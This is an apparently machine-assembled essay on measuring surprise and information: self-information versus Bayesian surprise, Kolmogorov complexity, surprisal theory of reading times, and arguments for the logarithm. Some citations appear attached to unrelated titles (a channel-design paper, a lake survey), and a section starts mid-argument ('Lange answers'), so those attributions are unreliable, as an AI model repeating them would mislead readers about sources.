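*Inverse Design of Finite-State Channels by Dynamic Measure Matching* (2026) shows that Bayesian surprise, averaged over all possible observations, equals the average mutual information between hypothesis and observation. With a prior of one in a million, the average for 20 tosses is about 0.00002 bits. Although 20 heads almost never occur, that result accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average.

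### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise fades as evidence accumulates. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. A head on the first toss carries 1 bit of self-information and 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, another head still carries 1 bit of self-information but only 0.007 bits of Bayesian surprise. That is reasonable for a coin, but Bayesian surprise can miss a real anomaly for the same reason. Their example is the J particle, whose unusually long lifetime would hardly have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes in general.

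One remedy compares the observer's current beliefs with those a beginner would form from the new observation alone. Wang and colleagues propose tracking how new observations change the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs. Their measure therefore reflects how learning progresses over many observations and can be positive or negative.

Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, argues for distinguishing self-information from Bayesian surprise. If a poor footballer scores with a spectacular bicycle kick, spectators may find the goal extraordinary but attribute it to luck and think no better of the player. Rovetta uses the S-value, the negative base-2 logarithm of a P-value. A P-value is the probability, under a given hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

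If the hypothesis is that the coin does not favour heads, 20 heads in 20 tosses have an S-value of 20 bits. The mixed sequence has ten heads, and a fair coin gives ten or more heads 59 per cent of the time, so its S-value is 0.77 bits. The S-values differ because the analyst has chosen the number of heads as the relevant feature. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) stresses that the S-value is a benchmark based on comparison with a run of heads, not a universal scale of surprise.

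Rovetta also considers calling a hypothesis surprising when the data have a high S-value under it, but warns that this invites a common fallacy. People may confuse the probability of the data under a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. For the fair coin after 20 heads, the first is about 0.000001 and the second is about 0.49.

Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, asks how much else an observer can infer from an answer. Suppose a learner wants the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If all four combinations are equally likely, the first answer carries 1 bit and leaves the other question open. If the learner knows that the answers differ, the first answer still carries 1 bit but settles both questions, which removes 2 bits of uncertainty if we count each question separately. Bayesian surprise does not distinguish the two cases. It is 1 bit in both, because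 the answer rules out half the possibilities each time.

### The shortest description

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, point out that an event can surprise people before they have any rival hypothesis in mind, as when a brick comes through the window or a driver sees 66,666 km on the odometer. They propose that people are surprised when they find a pattern where they expected only random noise. "Twenty heads" completely describes one of our sequences, while the mixed sequence seems to have no description shorter than a list of its tosses.

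The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), makes this idea precise. It is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print x. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) defines the randomness deficiency of x as approximately its self-information minus its complexity:

−log₂ P(x) − K(x)

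For n tosses of a fair coin, the difference between a sequence's self-information and the length of its shortest description is n − K(x). It is large when the sequence can be described in far fewer than n bits.

Sequences with large deficiencies are rare. Fewer than 2^(n−d) programs are shorter than n − d digits, so fewer than 2^(n−d) of the 2^n possible sequences have such a short description. A fair coin therefore produces one of them with probability below 2^(−d). *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) treats a complexity of n − d as evidence against a fair coin with a P-value of 2^(−d). An event with probability 2^(−1000) and complexity 100 is then as strong evidence against chance as a P-value of 2^(−900).

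This approach is closer to the Bayesian one than it looks, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes the two theories as converging. Suppose an observer gives a prior probability of 2^(−K(x)) to a mechanism that always produces x, so that simpler mechanisms are more plausible. After x occurs, the odds on this mechanism against a fair coin are proportional to 2^(−K(x))/2^(−n), or 2^(n−K(x)), where the exponent is the randomness deficiency. A magician who favours the mixed sequence is implausible under this prior, because describing that preference takes about as many digits as listing the sequence.

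Complexity depends on the choice of computer, since a machine with a built-in command for the mixed sequence could print it from a very short program. Changing the computer alters K(x) by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a million tosses, but it could exceed 20 bits, which is more than the self-information of our sequences. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) holds that 1001011100 is objectively more random than 0101010101, but for strings this short, a different computer could make 0101010101 the more complex of the two. No program can calculate K(x) for every sequence, so in practice people have to rely on the patterns they notice.

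A pattern can also lie in the relation between two events. Maguire and colleagues recount that in 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers in two consecutive draws, and a commission investigated. The repeat was suspicious even if the numbers themselves had no pattern, because anyone who knew the first draw could describe the second completely as "the same again".

### How the event is described

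Lange answers that 20 heads are much less likely than ten heads and ten tails, because 184,756 sequences contain ten of each and only one contains 20 heads. If a report gives only the number of heads, "ten heads" has a probability of 0.176 and carries 2.5 bits, while "20 heads" still carries 20 bits. By the chain rule, the 20 bits in the mixed sequence consist of 2.5 for the number of heads and 17.5 for their order. For 20 heads, the number accounts for all 20 bits, since only one order is possible. Weaver's index now differs between the two results as well, at about 131,000 for 20 heads and 0.71 for ten.

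But the number of heads is not always the right thing to report. The alternating sequence HTHTHT… also has ten heads, so it would carry only 2.5 bits, although it looks almost as suspicious as 20 heads. Another description even reverses the original result. If a report gives only the number of tosses that agree with Lange's mixed sequence, the mixed sequence agrees in all 20 places and carries 20 bits, while 20 heads agree in ten places and carry 2.5. Probability theory alone gives no reason to prefer counting heads, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a suspicion that the coin is biased.

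Descriptions can also be too detailed. Bunescu and Uduehi discuss the phrase "an infestation of Congressmen". After "an infestation of", readers strongly expect a pest, but no particular one. Suppose 90 pest names each have a probability of 0.01, and "Congressmen" has a probability of 0.001. The self-information of "Congressmen" is then 3.3 bits higher than that of the most likely single word, but 9.8 bits higher than that of the pests as a group, whose total probability is 0.9.

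Bayesian surprise depends less on how the outcome is described than self-information does. If the hypotheses differ only in the coin's probability of heads, and the tosses are independent, the order of the results doesn't affect the revised probabilities. Reporting only the number of heads then gives the same Bayesian surprise as reporting the full sequence, both for the run of 20 heads and for the mixed sequence with ten. The order matters if the observer also considers a machine that alternates heads and tails.

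### Continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity such as length, every exact value has probability 0, so people often use the negative logarithm of the probability density, which is probability per unit of length. The result depends on the unit of length. If a rod is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 2 metres, the density is 0.5 per metre, and −log₂ 0.5 = 1. In centimetres, the density is 0.005 and the result is 7.64, which is higher by log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The result can also be negative. If the range is only half a metre, the density is 2 per metre and the result is −1.

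The self-information of an interval doesn't depend on the unit of length. For the rod with the 2-metre range, a length between 1.200 and 1.201 metres has a probability of 0.0005 and carries 10.97 bits. Each further decimal place adds 3.32 bits, without limit.

The difference in bits between two values of the same quantity also stays the same when the unit changes from metres to centimetres, because both scores shift by 6.64 bits. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a value two standard deviations from the mean always scores 2.89 bits more than the mean itself. Wang and colleagues describe the negative log density of a normal distribution as proportional to the squared distance from the mean, but the formula also contains an added constant, which changes with the unit.

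These differences can change when the same outcomes are described by a different quantity. Suppose the side of a square is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 2 metres. Sides of 0.5 and 1 metre have the same density, so their negative log densities differ by zero. A small increase in the side adds more area to a large square than to a small one, so the probability is spread more thinly over large areas. The density is 0.5 per square metre at an area of 0.25 square metres and 0.25 at an area of 1, so the negative log densities are 1 and 2, a difference of 1 bit.

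Neither change affects the ratio of two distributions' densities at the same value, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor. Suppose a measurement narrows the rod's possible range from 2 metres to half a metre. Within the new range, the density rises from 0.5 to 2 per metre, or from 0.005 to 0.02 per centimetre. The ratio is 4 either way, so the Bayesian surprise is 2 bits. *A decade of airborne electromagnetic surveying Lake Menindee (Australia)* (2026) uses such ratios to define the information gained from a survey.

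| Quantity | Metres to centimetres | Side to area |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log density at one value | Rises by 6.64 bits | Can change |
| Difference between two values, same distribution | Unchanged | Can change |
| Excess over the average (Good's index) | Unchanged | Can change |
| Difference between two distributions, same value | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bayesian surprise | Unchanged | Unchanged |
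| Self-information of an interval | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Landsman regards Shannon's entropy as a special case of relative entropy that compares a distribution with a uniform one. The uniform distribution gives every sequence of 20 coin tosses the same probability. For squares, a distribution that is uniform over side length is not uniform over area, so one has to choose which of the two to make uniform before making the comparison.

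## Whether human reactions follow the logarithm

Most people find 20 heads in a row more surprising than an equally improbable mixed sequence, so no function of probability alone can match every reaction. Self-information might still predict something narrower, such as how long a person takes to press a button or read a word. The axioms do not guarantee this, because they concern amounts of information and not the speed of people's responses. A close fit would therefore be a discovery about people, but neither a close fit nor a poor one would prove or refute the axioms, since −log p is the only function that satisfies them in either case.

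### Reaction times

In the early 1950s, W. E. Hick and Ray Hyman studied how quickly people respond when any of several signals might appear. Psychologists summarise the results as the Hick–Hyman law, under which mean response time increases linearly with the entropy of the signal. Each doubling of the number of equally likely signals adds 1 bit of entropy, so it should add the same delay.

The law describes average response times, so it is weaker evidence about single events than it appears. When n signals are equally likely, the entropy and the self-information of each signal are both log n, so the response times can't show which of the two they depend on. If one light comes on 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.47 bits on every trial, but the common light carries 0.15 bits and the rare one 3.32. A law about mean response times makes no separate prediction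 for each light. The original experiments also increased the number of possible responses along with the number of signals. With visual signals and spoken responses, uncertainty about the response accounts for most of the delay.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce concluded that information theory had left psychology with little more than the word "bit". His main explanation was that Shannon's theory treats outcomes as interchangeable labels. An engineer can swap two codewords without affecting anything that matters, but the tones in a loudness experiment differ by measurable amounts, and listeners respond to those differences. Their judgement of a tone depends strongly on the previous trial if the two tones are close in loudness, and hardly at all if they are far apart. The probabilities of the tones don't capture this structure. Luce made an exception for experiments with only two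 stimuli, where it largely disappears.

Donald Laming published a book on information theory and reaction times in 1968, but later, unpublished results led him to call the approach hopeless. His critique, *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, observes that in each psychological application, researchers look for a function of probability that is additive over independent events, which has to be a logarithm. They therefore require the logarithm before they measure anything, whereas researchers who study reading treat it as a prediction that could be false.

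### Why reading times might be logarithmic

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 proposed that the effort needed to process a word grows in proportion to its self-information given the words before it. Psycholinguists call this surprisal theory.

*The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) describes a simple alternative. Suppose readers guess each word before they see it, choosing each candidate as often as it occurs in that context, and lose a fixed time t whenever they are wrong. A word of probability p then delays them by an average of (1 − p) × t, which is proportional to the content measure 1 − p.

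The two accounts differ most for improbable words. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that a logarithmic effect depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 should slow readers as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5. If readers guess, the fall from 1 to 0.5 should slow them ten times as much.

Levy derived the logarithm from Bayesian surprise. In his theory, a reader assigns probabilities to every possible interpretation of the sentence, and the effort of reading a word is how much it changes those probabilities. If each interpretation specifies the exact words, every interpretation consistent with the new word had already given it a probability of 1. The remainder that usually separates self-information from Bayesian surprise is then zero, so the effort equals the word's self-information.

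Self-information and Bayesian surprise differ if interpretations specify only the meaning. When "sofa" and "couch" are equally likely and mean the same thing, the choice between them carries 1 bit of self-information and no Bayesian surprise. Smith and Levy point out that alternatives with similar meanings can differ greatly in predictability, though they should be about equally easy to fit into the sentence. Such pairs could help separate the two measures, which a general curve relating reading time to probability cannot do.

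Another explanation comes from Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader, a model in which a reader collects noisy visual samples until one word is probable enough. If each sample doubles the odds on the correct word, a word that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs about ten samples to reach even odds, and one that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 needs about twenty. The number of samples therefore grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against the word, which is almost equal to self-information for improbable words.

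Smith and Levy propose their own explanation, which resembles the argument from additivity. They suppose that readers process a word in k small fragments, and that the time for each fragment depends on its probability given the earlier ones. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, and their times add up to the word's time.

Suppose each fragment of probability x takes time 1 − x, as in the guessing model, and all the fragments of a word are equally probable. The table compares two words:

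| Fragments per word | Time for a word of probability 1/100 | Time for a word of probability 1/10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 6.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 8.80 | 1.95 |
| Limit | 4.61 | 9.21 | 2 |

The two words take almost the same time when each is a single fragment, but the rarer word takes nearly twice as long when they are split into many, which matches the logarithm. The total approaches −ln p because each fragment's probability x is then close to 1, where 1 − x is almost equal to −ln x. Any smooth rule for the fragments gives a logarithm in the limit, provided that the time starts to rise at a steady rate as soon as a fragment's probability falls below 1. The squared logarithm does not meet this condition, and its total shrinks to zero.

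Additivity here is a claim about how readers spend their time, and it could be false. Smith and Levy note that it doesn't require readers to finish one fragment before starting the next. The times for the fragments can still add up when the work overlaps, if that work draws on a shared pool of resources, so that doing more at once slows everything down.

### Evidence from natural text

Smith and Levy tested the prediction on two sets of data. In one, an eye tracker recorded the eye movements of 10 people as each read 51,502 words of British newspaper text. In the other, 35 students read short passages by pressing a button to reveal each word, and the analysis left out three whose answers to comprehension questions were no better than chance. Smith and Levy estimated each word's probability mainly from the two words before it, using counts from a large collection of British English.

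They then fitted a flexible curve, controlling for each word's length and frequency. Plotted against the logarithm of probability, the curve was straight from near certainty down to one in a million. They also estimated a squared term, which would have revealed a steeper curve, at −0.05 in the first dataset and 0.04 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Nine of the ten newspaper readers individually showed a clear effect. On this curve, a word with probability 1/100 is closer to a word that is certain than to a one-in-a-million word, because it is 6.64 bits from the first and 13.29 from the second.

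### A controlled experiment

Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, doubted that this curve showed the effect of predictability. Probabilities based on the two preceding words leave out most of the context, and they correlate strongly (about 0.8) with the word's overall frequency. Frequency has a logarithmic effect on reading, so if it is imperfectly controlled for, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of context.

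They therefore placed the same word in three different contexts. "Glasses", for example, is easy to guess after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" and hard after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". About 90 other people had read each sentence up to the target word and completed it. The share who gave the target word is its cloze probability, which averaged 91, 20 and 1 per cent in the three contexts.

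In the first experiment, 216 people read the sentences word by word. They took 933, 953 and 957 milliseconds to read the critical word and the two after it, in order from the most to the least probable critical word. In the second, 36 students heard a sentence without its last word and named a picture of the missing object, which took 424, 597 and 644 milliseconds in the same order. The table compares the increase in time at each step down in probability with the two predictions.

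| | From 91% to 20% | From 20% to 1% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by 1 − p | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Predicted by −log₂ p | 2.19 | 4.32 | 1.98 |
| Self-paced reading | 20 ms | 4 ms | 0.20 |
| Picture naming | 173 ms | 47 ms | 0.27 |

The results of both experiments closely match 1 − p and contradict the logarithm. A linear function of probability also fitted better for each of the 36 people who named pictures. Brothers and Kuperberg then combined eight earlier eye-tracking experiments, with 218 participants in total, and again found effects that were linear in probability.

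The weak point is the measurement of low probabilities. If a word has a true probability of 1/1,000, there is a 91 per cent chance that none of 90 people will give it, so it usually scores zero. A one-in-a-million word usually scores zero too, though it has twice the self-information. Brothers and Kuperberg checked for this problem by adding to their analysis the probabilities from two language models, programs that estimate the probability of each possible next word. Neither model's probabilities explained anything beyond what the cloze figures already explained.

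Imprecise estimates of the lowest probabilities can't by themselves reconcile the results with the logarithm, either. If the words in the third condition really had probabilities far below 1 per cent, the logarithm would predict an even larger second step. Its defenders have to argue that cloze figures don't accurately measure what readers expect, perhaps because completing a sentence at leisure differs from reading one.

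### Larger samples and the same sentences again

In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) combined six English datasets totalling more than 2.2 million observations. They took word probabilities from five language models, ranging from a table of word counts to OpenAI's large neural network GPT-3. They modelled reading time as a linear function of either probability or self-information raised to a power (1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2), and judged each curve by how well it predicted reading times left out of the fitting.

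The straight line in probability did worst, and the first power, the logarithm itself, did best. Its margin over neighbouring powers was small, and Shain and colleagues acknowledge that slightly different curves are hard to tell apart using reading data. The evidence against 1 − p is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly −log p. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also found that how long readers' eyes first rest on a word rises linearly with self-information.

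Shain and colleagues also reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's self-paced reading times with probabilities from GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. The logarithm fitted better than the straight line, and the GPT-2 probabilities explained the reading times as well as the cloze probabilities had. Which curve fits these reading times better therefore depends on where the probabilities come from.

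Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same sentences and an eye tracker. Their preprint, *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, reports a logarithmic effect on how long readers first look at a word, and apparently also on the odds that they skip it. The pattern was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. For ordinary reading, the evidence now favours a logarithmic effect. The picture-naming result remains good evidence for a linear effect, though in a task that also requires people to find and say a word.

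### Steeper curves and the choice of language model

Some researchers expected a curve steeper than the logarithm because it would explain why speakers tend to spread information evenly. Suppose effort grows with the square of self-information. Two words that carry 5 bits each then take 25 + 25 = 50 units of effort, while words that carry 9 bits and 1 bit take 81 + 1 = 82. If effort grows in proportion to self-information, both pairs take the same effort.

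Clara Meister and colleagues reported such a curve in 2021, as did Jacob Hoover and colleagues in 2023. According to Shain and colleagues, Meister's best evidence came from people's ratings of how acceptable sentences are, and the evidence from reading times was less clear. Hoover's evidence came from a single self-paced reading dataset. Shain and colleagues also found a slightly steeper curve in that dataset, but not across all six datasets.

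They also found that the curve's shape depends on the language model. The logarithm did best with GPT-2, but the power 4/3 did better than the logarithm with the larger GPT-J, and the square did better with GPT-3. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues that likewise found that the shape varies with the model.

A model's probability estimates could make a linear response look curved. Suppose a reader slows down by 4 milliseconds per bit, and three words carry 2, 6 and 12 bits by the reader's own expectations. A model trained on the text being read might assign them only 2, 5 and 8 bits. The delay then rises by 16 milliseconds over the model's first three extra bits and by 24 over the next three, so the plotted curve steepens even though the reader's response is linear.

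Shain and colleagues suspect that this happened with GPT-3, since all the texts were available online. They also distrust the steeper curves because GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has more than 1,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that larger models still fit worse when they were trained without the texts, so memorisation is not the main reason. It could still distort the curve for GPT-3, whose training data are private.

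The models' probabilities also don't match human responses closely. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models with human completions of 3,085 sentences. The best correlation between a model's probabilities and the cloze probabilities (the share of people who gave each word) was about 0.45. Agreement was worse for improbable words, which best distinguish the logarithm from rival functions.

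*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) finds that a word's self-information in context predicts reading time less well than its self-information without context, which depends only on how common the word is. Although Smith and Levy controlled for frequency, as did Shain and colleagues, this result leaves Brothers and Kuperberg's concern about frequency unresolved.

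### When a good fit means little

Ryan Cotterell, one of Shain's co-authors, has since argued that a good fit may show nothing. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), he proves that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of delays there is a language model under which the delays are a straight-line function of self-information.

Suppose three words could come next, and they delay a reader by 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds. If every 10 milliseconds counts as one halving, the words get probabilities in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08, so the words carry 0.70, 1.70 and 3.70 bits. The delay is then exactly 10 milliseconds per bit, plus a constant 3 milliseconds. Surprisal theory allows the constant to differ between contexts, so the same method works for every context.

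A logarithmic curve is evidence that reading times follow the logarithm only if the model supplying the probabilities was chosen without using those reading times. Smith and Levy met this condition, because they chose their model for its accuracy in predicting text. Shain and colleagues met it less fully, since they gave most weight to GPT-2 because it fitted the reading times best.

Cotterell argues that researchers used to have a safeguard in their assumption that the right probabilities were those of written text, which implied that better models of text would predict reading times better. This prediction held for a while, but beyond a certain size, models that are better at predicting text are worse at predicting reading times. A 2025 study by Lin and Schuler found the same trend in brain scans. Cotterell proposes deriving the probabilities from independent facts about readers, such as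 the limits of their memory. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) is more permissive, treating the suitability of self-information as an empirical question for each task.

Even with the right probabilities, the delay per bit need not be constant. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* describes an experiment in which 175 people read short articles while keeping track of the colour of the letters. The extra task left them less attention for reading and reduced the effect of predictability on their reading times, even though the words and contexts were the same. A replication had 96 participants.

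### Brain responses

About 400 milliseconds after a person reads or hears a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400, which is larger for unexpected words. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, Szewczyk and Federmeier compared its size with each word's probability. The size varied linearly with probability among expected words, but with the logarithm of probability among unexpected words. This difference remained when both sets of probabilities came from GPT-2, so it did not result from using cloze probabilities for one group and a language model's for the other.

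The logarithm roughly fit the data for all the words together, and adding a term for probability itself improved the fit. The improvement held in four further datasets. This suggests that readers both prepare for likely words, as the guessing account implies, and respond to differences between very unlikely ones. Shain and colleagues looked for the same mixture in reading times and did not find it. Adding probability to self-information improved predictions in only two of their six datasets, and in the larger of these, more probable words took longer to read, the opposite of the expected effect.

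## Convention or derived result

The logarithm can be both a convention and a theorem, because a measure of information has to settle four separate matters:

| Question | Usual answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two events is more informative? | The less probable one | A choice to ignore meaning and importance |
| Should the information in independent events add? | Yes | A choice of scale |
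| Which functions of probability then remain? | −c log p, with c positive | Proof |
| How large is c? | Large enough to give a coin toss 1 bit, for example | A choice of unit |

There is little disagreement about how to rank events by surprise. The alternatives 1 − p, 1/p − 1 and the squared logarithm all give the same ranking as −log p, and only someone who denies that information depends on probability alone would rank events differently. Nobody disputes the proof or the freedom to choose a unit. But the proof assumes that the information from independent events should add, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept that assumption.

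### Shannon's reasons

Shannon treated the logarithm as one of many possible measures. He wrote that when all messages are equally likely, their number "or any monotonic function of this number" can measure the information in choosing one of them. Monotonic here means rising whenever the number does. If each message has probability p, there are 1/p messages, so Shannon regarded 1/p as a legitimate measure. He agreed with Hartley that the logarithm was the most natural choice, and he gave three reasons for finding it more convenient.

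One reason for using the logarithm was practical, since the things engineers build and pay for tend to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Adding a relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm. Doubling the transmission time roughly squares the number of possible messages, which doubles the logarithm.

Shannon also thought the logarithm was closer to intuition, since two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. He considered this closely related to the logarithm's practical usefulness, because people measure things by counting how many times a common standard fits into them.

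Shannon's remaining reason was that the logarithm simplifies the mathematics, especially where limits are involved. His telegraph is an example. A dot takes 2 units of time, a dash 4, a space between letters 3 and a space between words 6, and no space may follow another. For long signals, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of possible signals by about 1.453. Shannon defines the capacity as the limit of the logarithm of this number divided by the time, which is log₂ 1.453, or about 0.539 bits per unit of time. Without logarithms, he would have needed the limit of the Tth root of the number of signals lasting T units, as T grows. The capacity of two such telegraphs side by side would then be 1.453 squared, although engineers would expect it to be twice the capacity of one.

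These are good reasons to prefer the logarithmic scale, but they don't make the other scale wrong. The punched-card example comes closest to an argument that it is. But a second card does square the number of possible contents, and Shannon only appeals to the intuition that "twice" describes the change better than "squared".

Shannon wrote that his axioms for entropy were "in no way necessary" for his theory. He included them mainly to make his later definitions plausible, and expected the "real justification" of those definitions to lie in their consequences. He then listed properties of entropy as further support. It is zero only when the outcome is certain, it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it rises whenever two unequal probabilities move closer together. The average of 1 − p also has these properties, so they show that entropy is a reasonable measure but not that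 it is the only one.

### Justification by use

Csiszár sided with Shannon in 2008, at the end of a survey of axiomatic results that included his own. He wrote that calling a quantity an information measure is justified by the theorems, "if any", that demonstrate its operational significance. He found many good papers and many weak ones in the axiomatic literature, and thought its main results of the previous thirty years mattered chiefly to specialists in functional equations. But he saw one clear benefit in proofs that no new measure with certain desirable properties exists, since they can save people a long search.

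Csiszár was more favourable to axioms about inference. Suppose someone has an initial guess at a list of probabilities, learns some constraints on them, and needs a rule for revising the guess. One of his axioms, locality, requires that when two groups of outcomes have separate constraints, the revised probabilities in one group do not depend on the constraints or the initial guess for the other. Another, transitivity, requires that imposing a weak constraint and then a stronger one that includes it gives the same result as imposing the stronger one directly. The only rule that satisfies these axioms, together with a regularity axiom and a scaling axiom, is to choose the permitted probabilities with the smallest relative entropy from the initial guess. Relative entropy also contains a logarithm, but these axioms are about how to reason, so a user can judge them by the conclusions they would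 lead to, which is harder to do with the axiom that information adds.

In the published notes of his 2026 lectures, Landsman quotes Shannon's disclaimer and adds "We agree!" He also acknowledges an element of choice in his informal argument for the logarithm. Surprise should be large when an outcome is unlikely, which suggests 1/p, but "one likes" the measure to be additive, which suggests log(1/p).

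Landsman's own justification comes from the theory of large deviations, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as observations accumulate. For a fair coin, the chance of at least 90 per cent heads in n tosses shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.531n). The number 0.531 is the relative entropy, in bits, between a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and a fair one. Repeated multiplication produces the exponential decay, and a logarithm is the natural way to find its rate.

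### The case for axioms

In 1965, Rényi held that the axiomatic and pragmatic approaches "complement each other" and that each should act as a control on the other. Csiszár quotes this view in *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian contributions to the field. Rényi's pragmatic standard was that only quantities that help solve concrete problems deserve to be called information measures, and he did not endorse the many poorly motivated generalisations that followed his own.

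Rényi's entropies show how the two approaches can work together. He reached them by asking which kinds of average are compatible with additivity, and then found a use for them in searching by random questions. Suppose that for each question, every object independently has the answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. For a large number of objects n, the number of questions needed to identify one particular object is about log₂ n divided by the Shannon entropy of an answer. With a million objects, this gives 19.93/0.469, or about 43 questions.

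Distinguishing every object from every other takes about 140, and the relevant quantity is now the Rényi entropy of order 2. Two given objects have the same answer to a question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same answers to k questions with probability 0.82^k. The number of pairs grows like n², so 0.82^k has to fall to about 1/n² before coincidences become rare. Solving for k gives

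k ≈ 2 log₂ n / log₂(1/0.82)

and log₂(1/0.82), or 0.286 bits, is the entropy of order 2. According to Csiszár, this was the first operational meaning anyone found for a Rényi entropy other than Shannon's. Landsman, despite agreeing with Shannon, acknowledges that these important entropies came originally from axiomatic work.

Aczél also thought that axiomatic work should help explain why some generalised measures may be useful and others not, a goal he stated in the subtitle of his 1984 survey. In the survey, he examines useful properties such as symmetry, bounds and behaviour when experiments are combined, and separates promising generalisations from "not so promising" ones.

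The pragmatic side doesn't really answer a further argument for axioms, which is that they apply directly to a single event, while theorems about use mostly concern averages and long runs. No binary code can use 2.585 digits for one roll of a die, and a gambler's growth rate means little after one race. Also, the length of the shortest code is a fact about codes, and calling it an amount of information requires some view of how information should behave. The axioms make that view explicit, so a critic can say which part to reject.

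The derivation depends most on additivity, which is the least obvious axiom. When its defenders say more than that it feels right, they tend to argue that it is useful, which was Shannon's original justification. I don't think this makes the axioms pointless, but it does mean that the step that introduces the logarithm rests on pragmatic reasons.

### Balsubramani's theorem

The boldest recent statement of the opposing view is in *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026), a paper about measuring how different several probability distributions are. It says the logarithm in such measures "is not a convention" but the only form the axioms permit.

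The axioms require that a measure of the difference between distributions never increase when the data are processed, add across independent experiments, and equal zero for identical distributions. The measure must also be finite when the ratios between the distributions' probabilities are bounded.

Proposition 3.1 applies these axioms to measures that depend only on a number called a Hellinger transform. In the simplest case, with two distributions, one multiplies the two probabilities of each outcome, takes the square root, and adds the results. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, this gives

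h = √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.894

The value of h is 1 when two distributions are identical and falls as they become easier to distinguish. The values multiply for independent experiments, so two tosses give 0.894² = 0.8. According to the proposition, the measure must be −c log h with c ≥ 0. With base-2 logarithms and c = 1, the difference between the coins is 0.161 bits for one toss and 0.322 for two.

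As in the familiar proof, additivity gives φ(hⁿ) = n φ(h) for the measure φ, and the squeeze between powers then determines φ, provided that φ never rises as h rises. The new step is to derive this condition. Suppose a clerk replaces some of the results with tosses of a fair coin. The two coins' records now look more alike, so h is closer to 1, and the difference cannot have grown, because the clerk has only processed the data. By replacing more or fewer results, the clerk can produce any value of h between the original one and 1, so φ never rises with h. The usual axioms for single events either assume monotonicity or derive it from non-negativity, whereas here it follows from the principle that processing data cannot increase the difference, which would be hard to reject.

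Additivity is still an assumption. The measure 1 − h meets the other requirements, but it gives 0.106 for one toss and 0.2 for two, which is slightly less than double. It is related to −log h in the same way that the content measure 1 − p is related to self-information. Balsubramani notes that dropping additivity allows a large class of other measures, but defends it because a useful measure has to keep track of repeated independent trials. Shannon could have defended additivity for relays in the same way. The logarithm is therefore "not a convention" in the sense that anyone who wants additivity has to use it.

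The proposition is also about differences between distributions, not single events, though the two are linked. When we learn that an event of probability p has occurred, we replace the original distribution with one confined to that event. For these two distributions h = √p, so −log h is half the event's self-information. For a six on a fair die, h is 0.408 and −log₂ h is 1.292 bits, half of 2.585. But the proposition does not cover this case, because it compares distributions that have the same possible outcomes, and learning of the event rules some outcomes out.

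The axioms also don't determine a unique measure of difference. Without the assumption that everything depends on a single Hellinger transform, they allow any positive combination of suitably scaled logarithms of such transforms, along with certain limits of them, such as relative entropy.

### Other scales for length

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things such as lengths and weights, offers a way to test the case for convention. *Basic Measurement Theory* separates the problem of justifying any assignment of numbers to objects from that of finding out how far the assignment is unique.

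For length, the facts to represent are which of two rods is longer and what happens when we lay rods end to end. Narens and Luce (1986) describe additive representations, in which a longer rod gets a larger number and laying rods end to end corresponds to adding their numbers. Any two such scales differ only by a constant factor, so the only choice left is the unit. But we don't have to use addition. We could represent the same facts by giving each rod the number 2 raised to its length in metres, so that laying rods end to end corresponds to multiplying their numbers. A 3-metre rod gets 8, a 4-metre rod gets 16, and the two end to end get 8 × 16 = 128, which is 2⁷.

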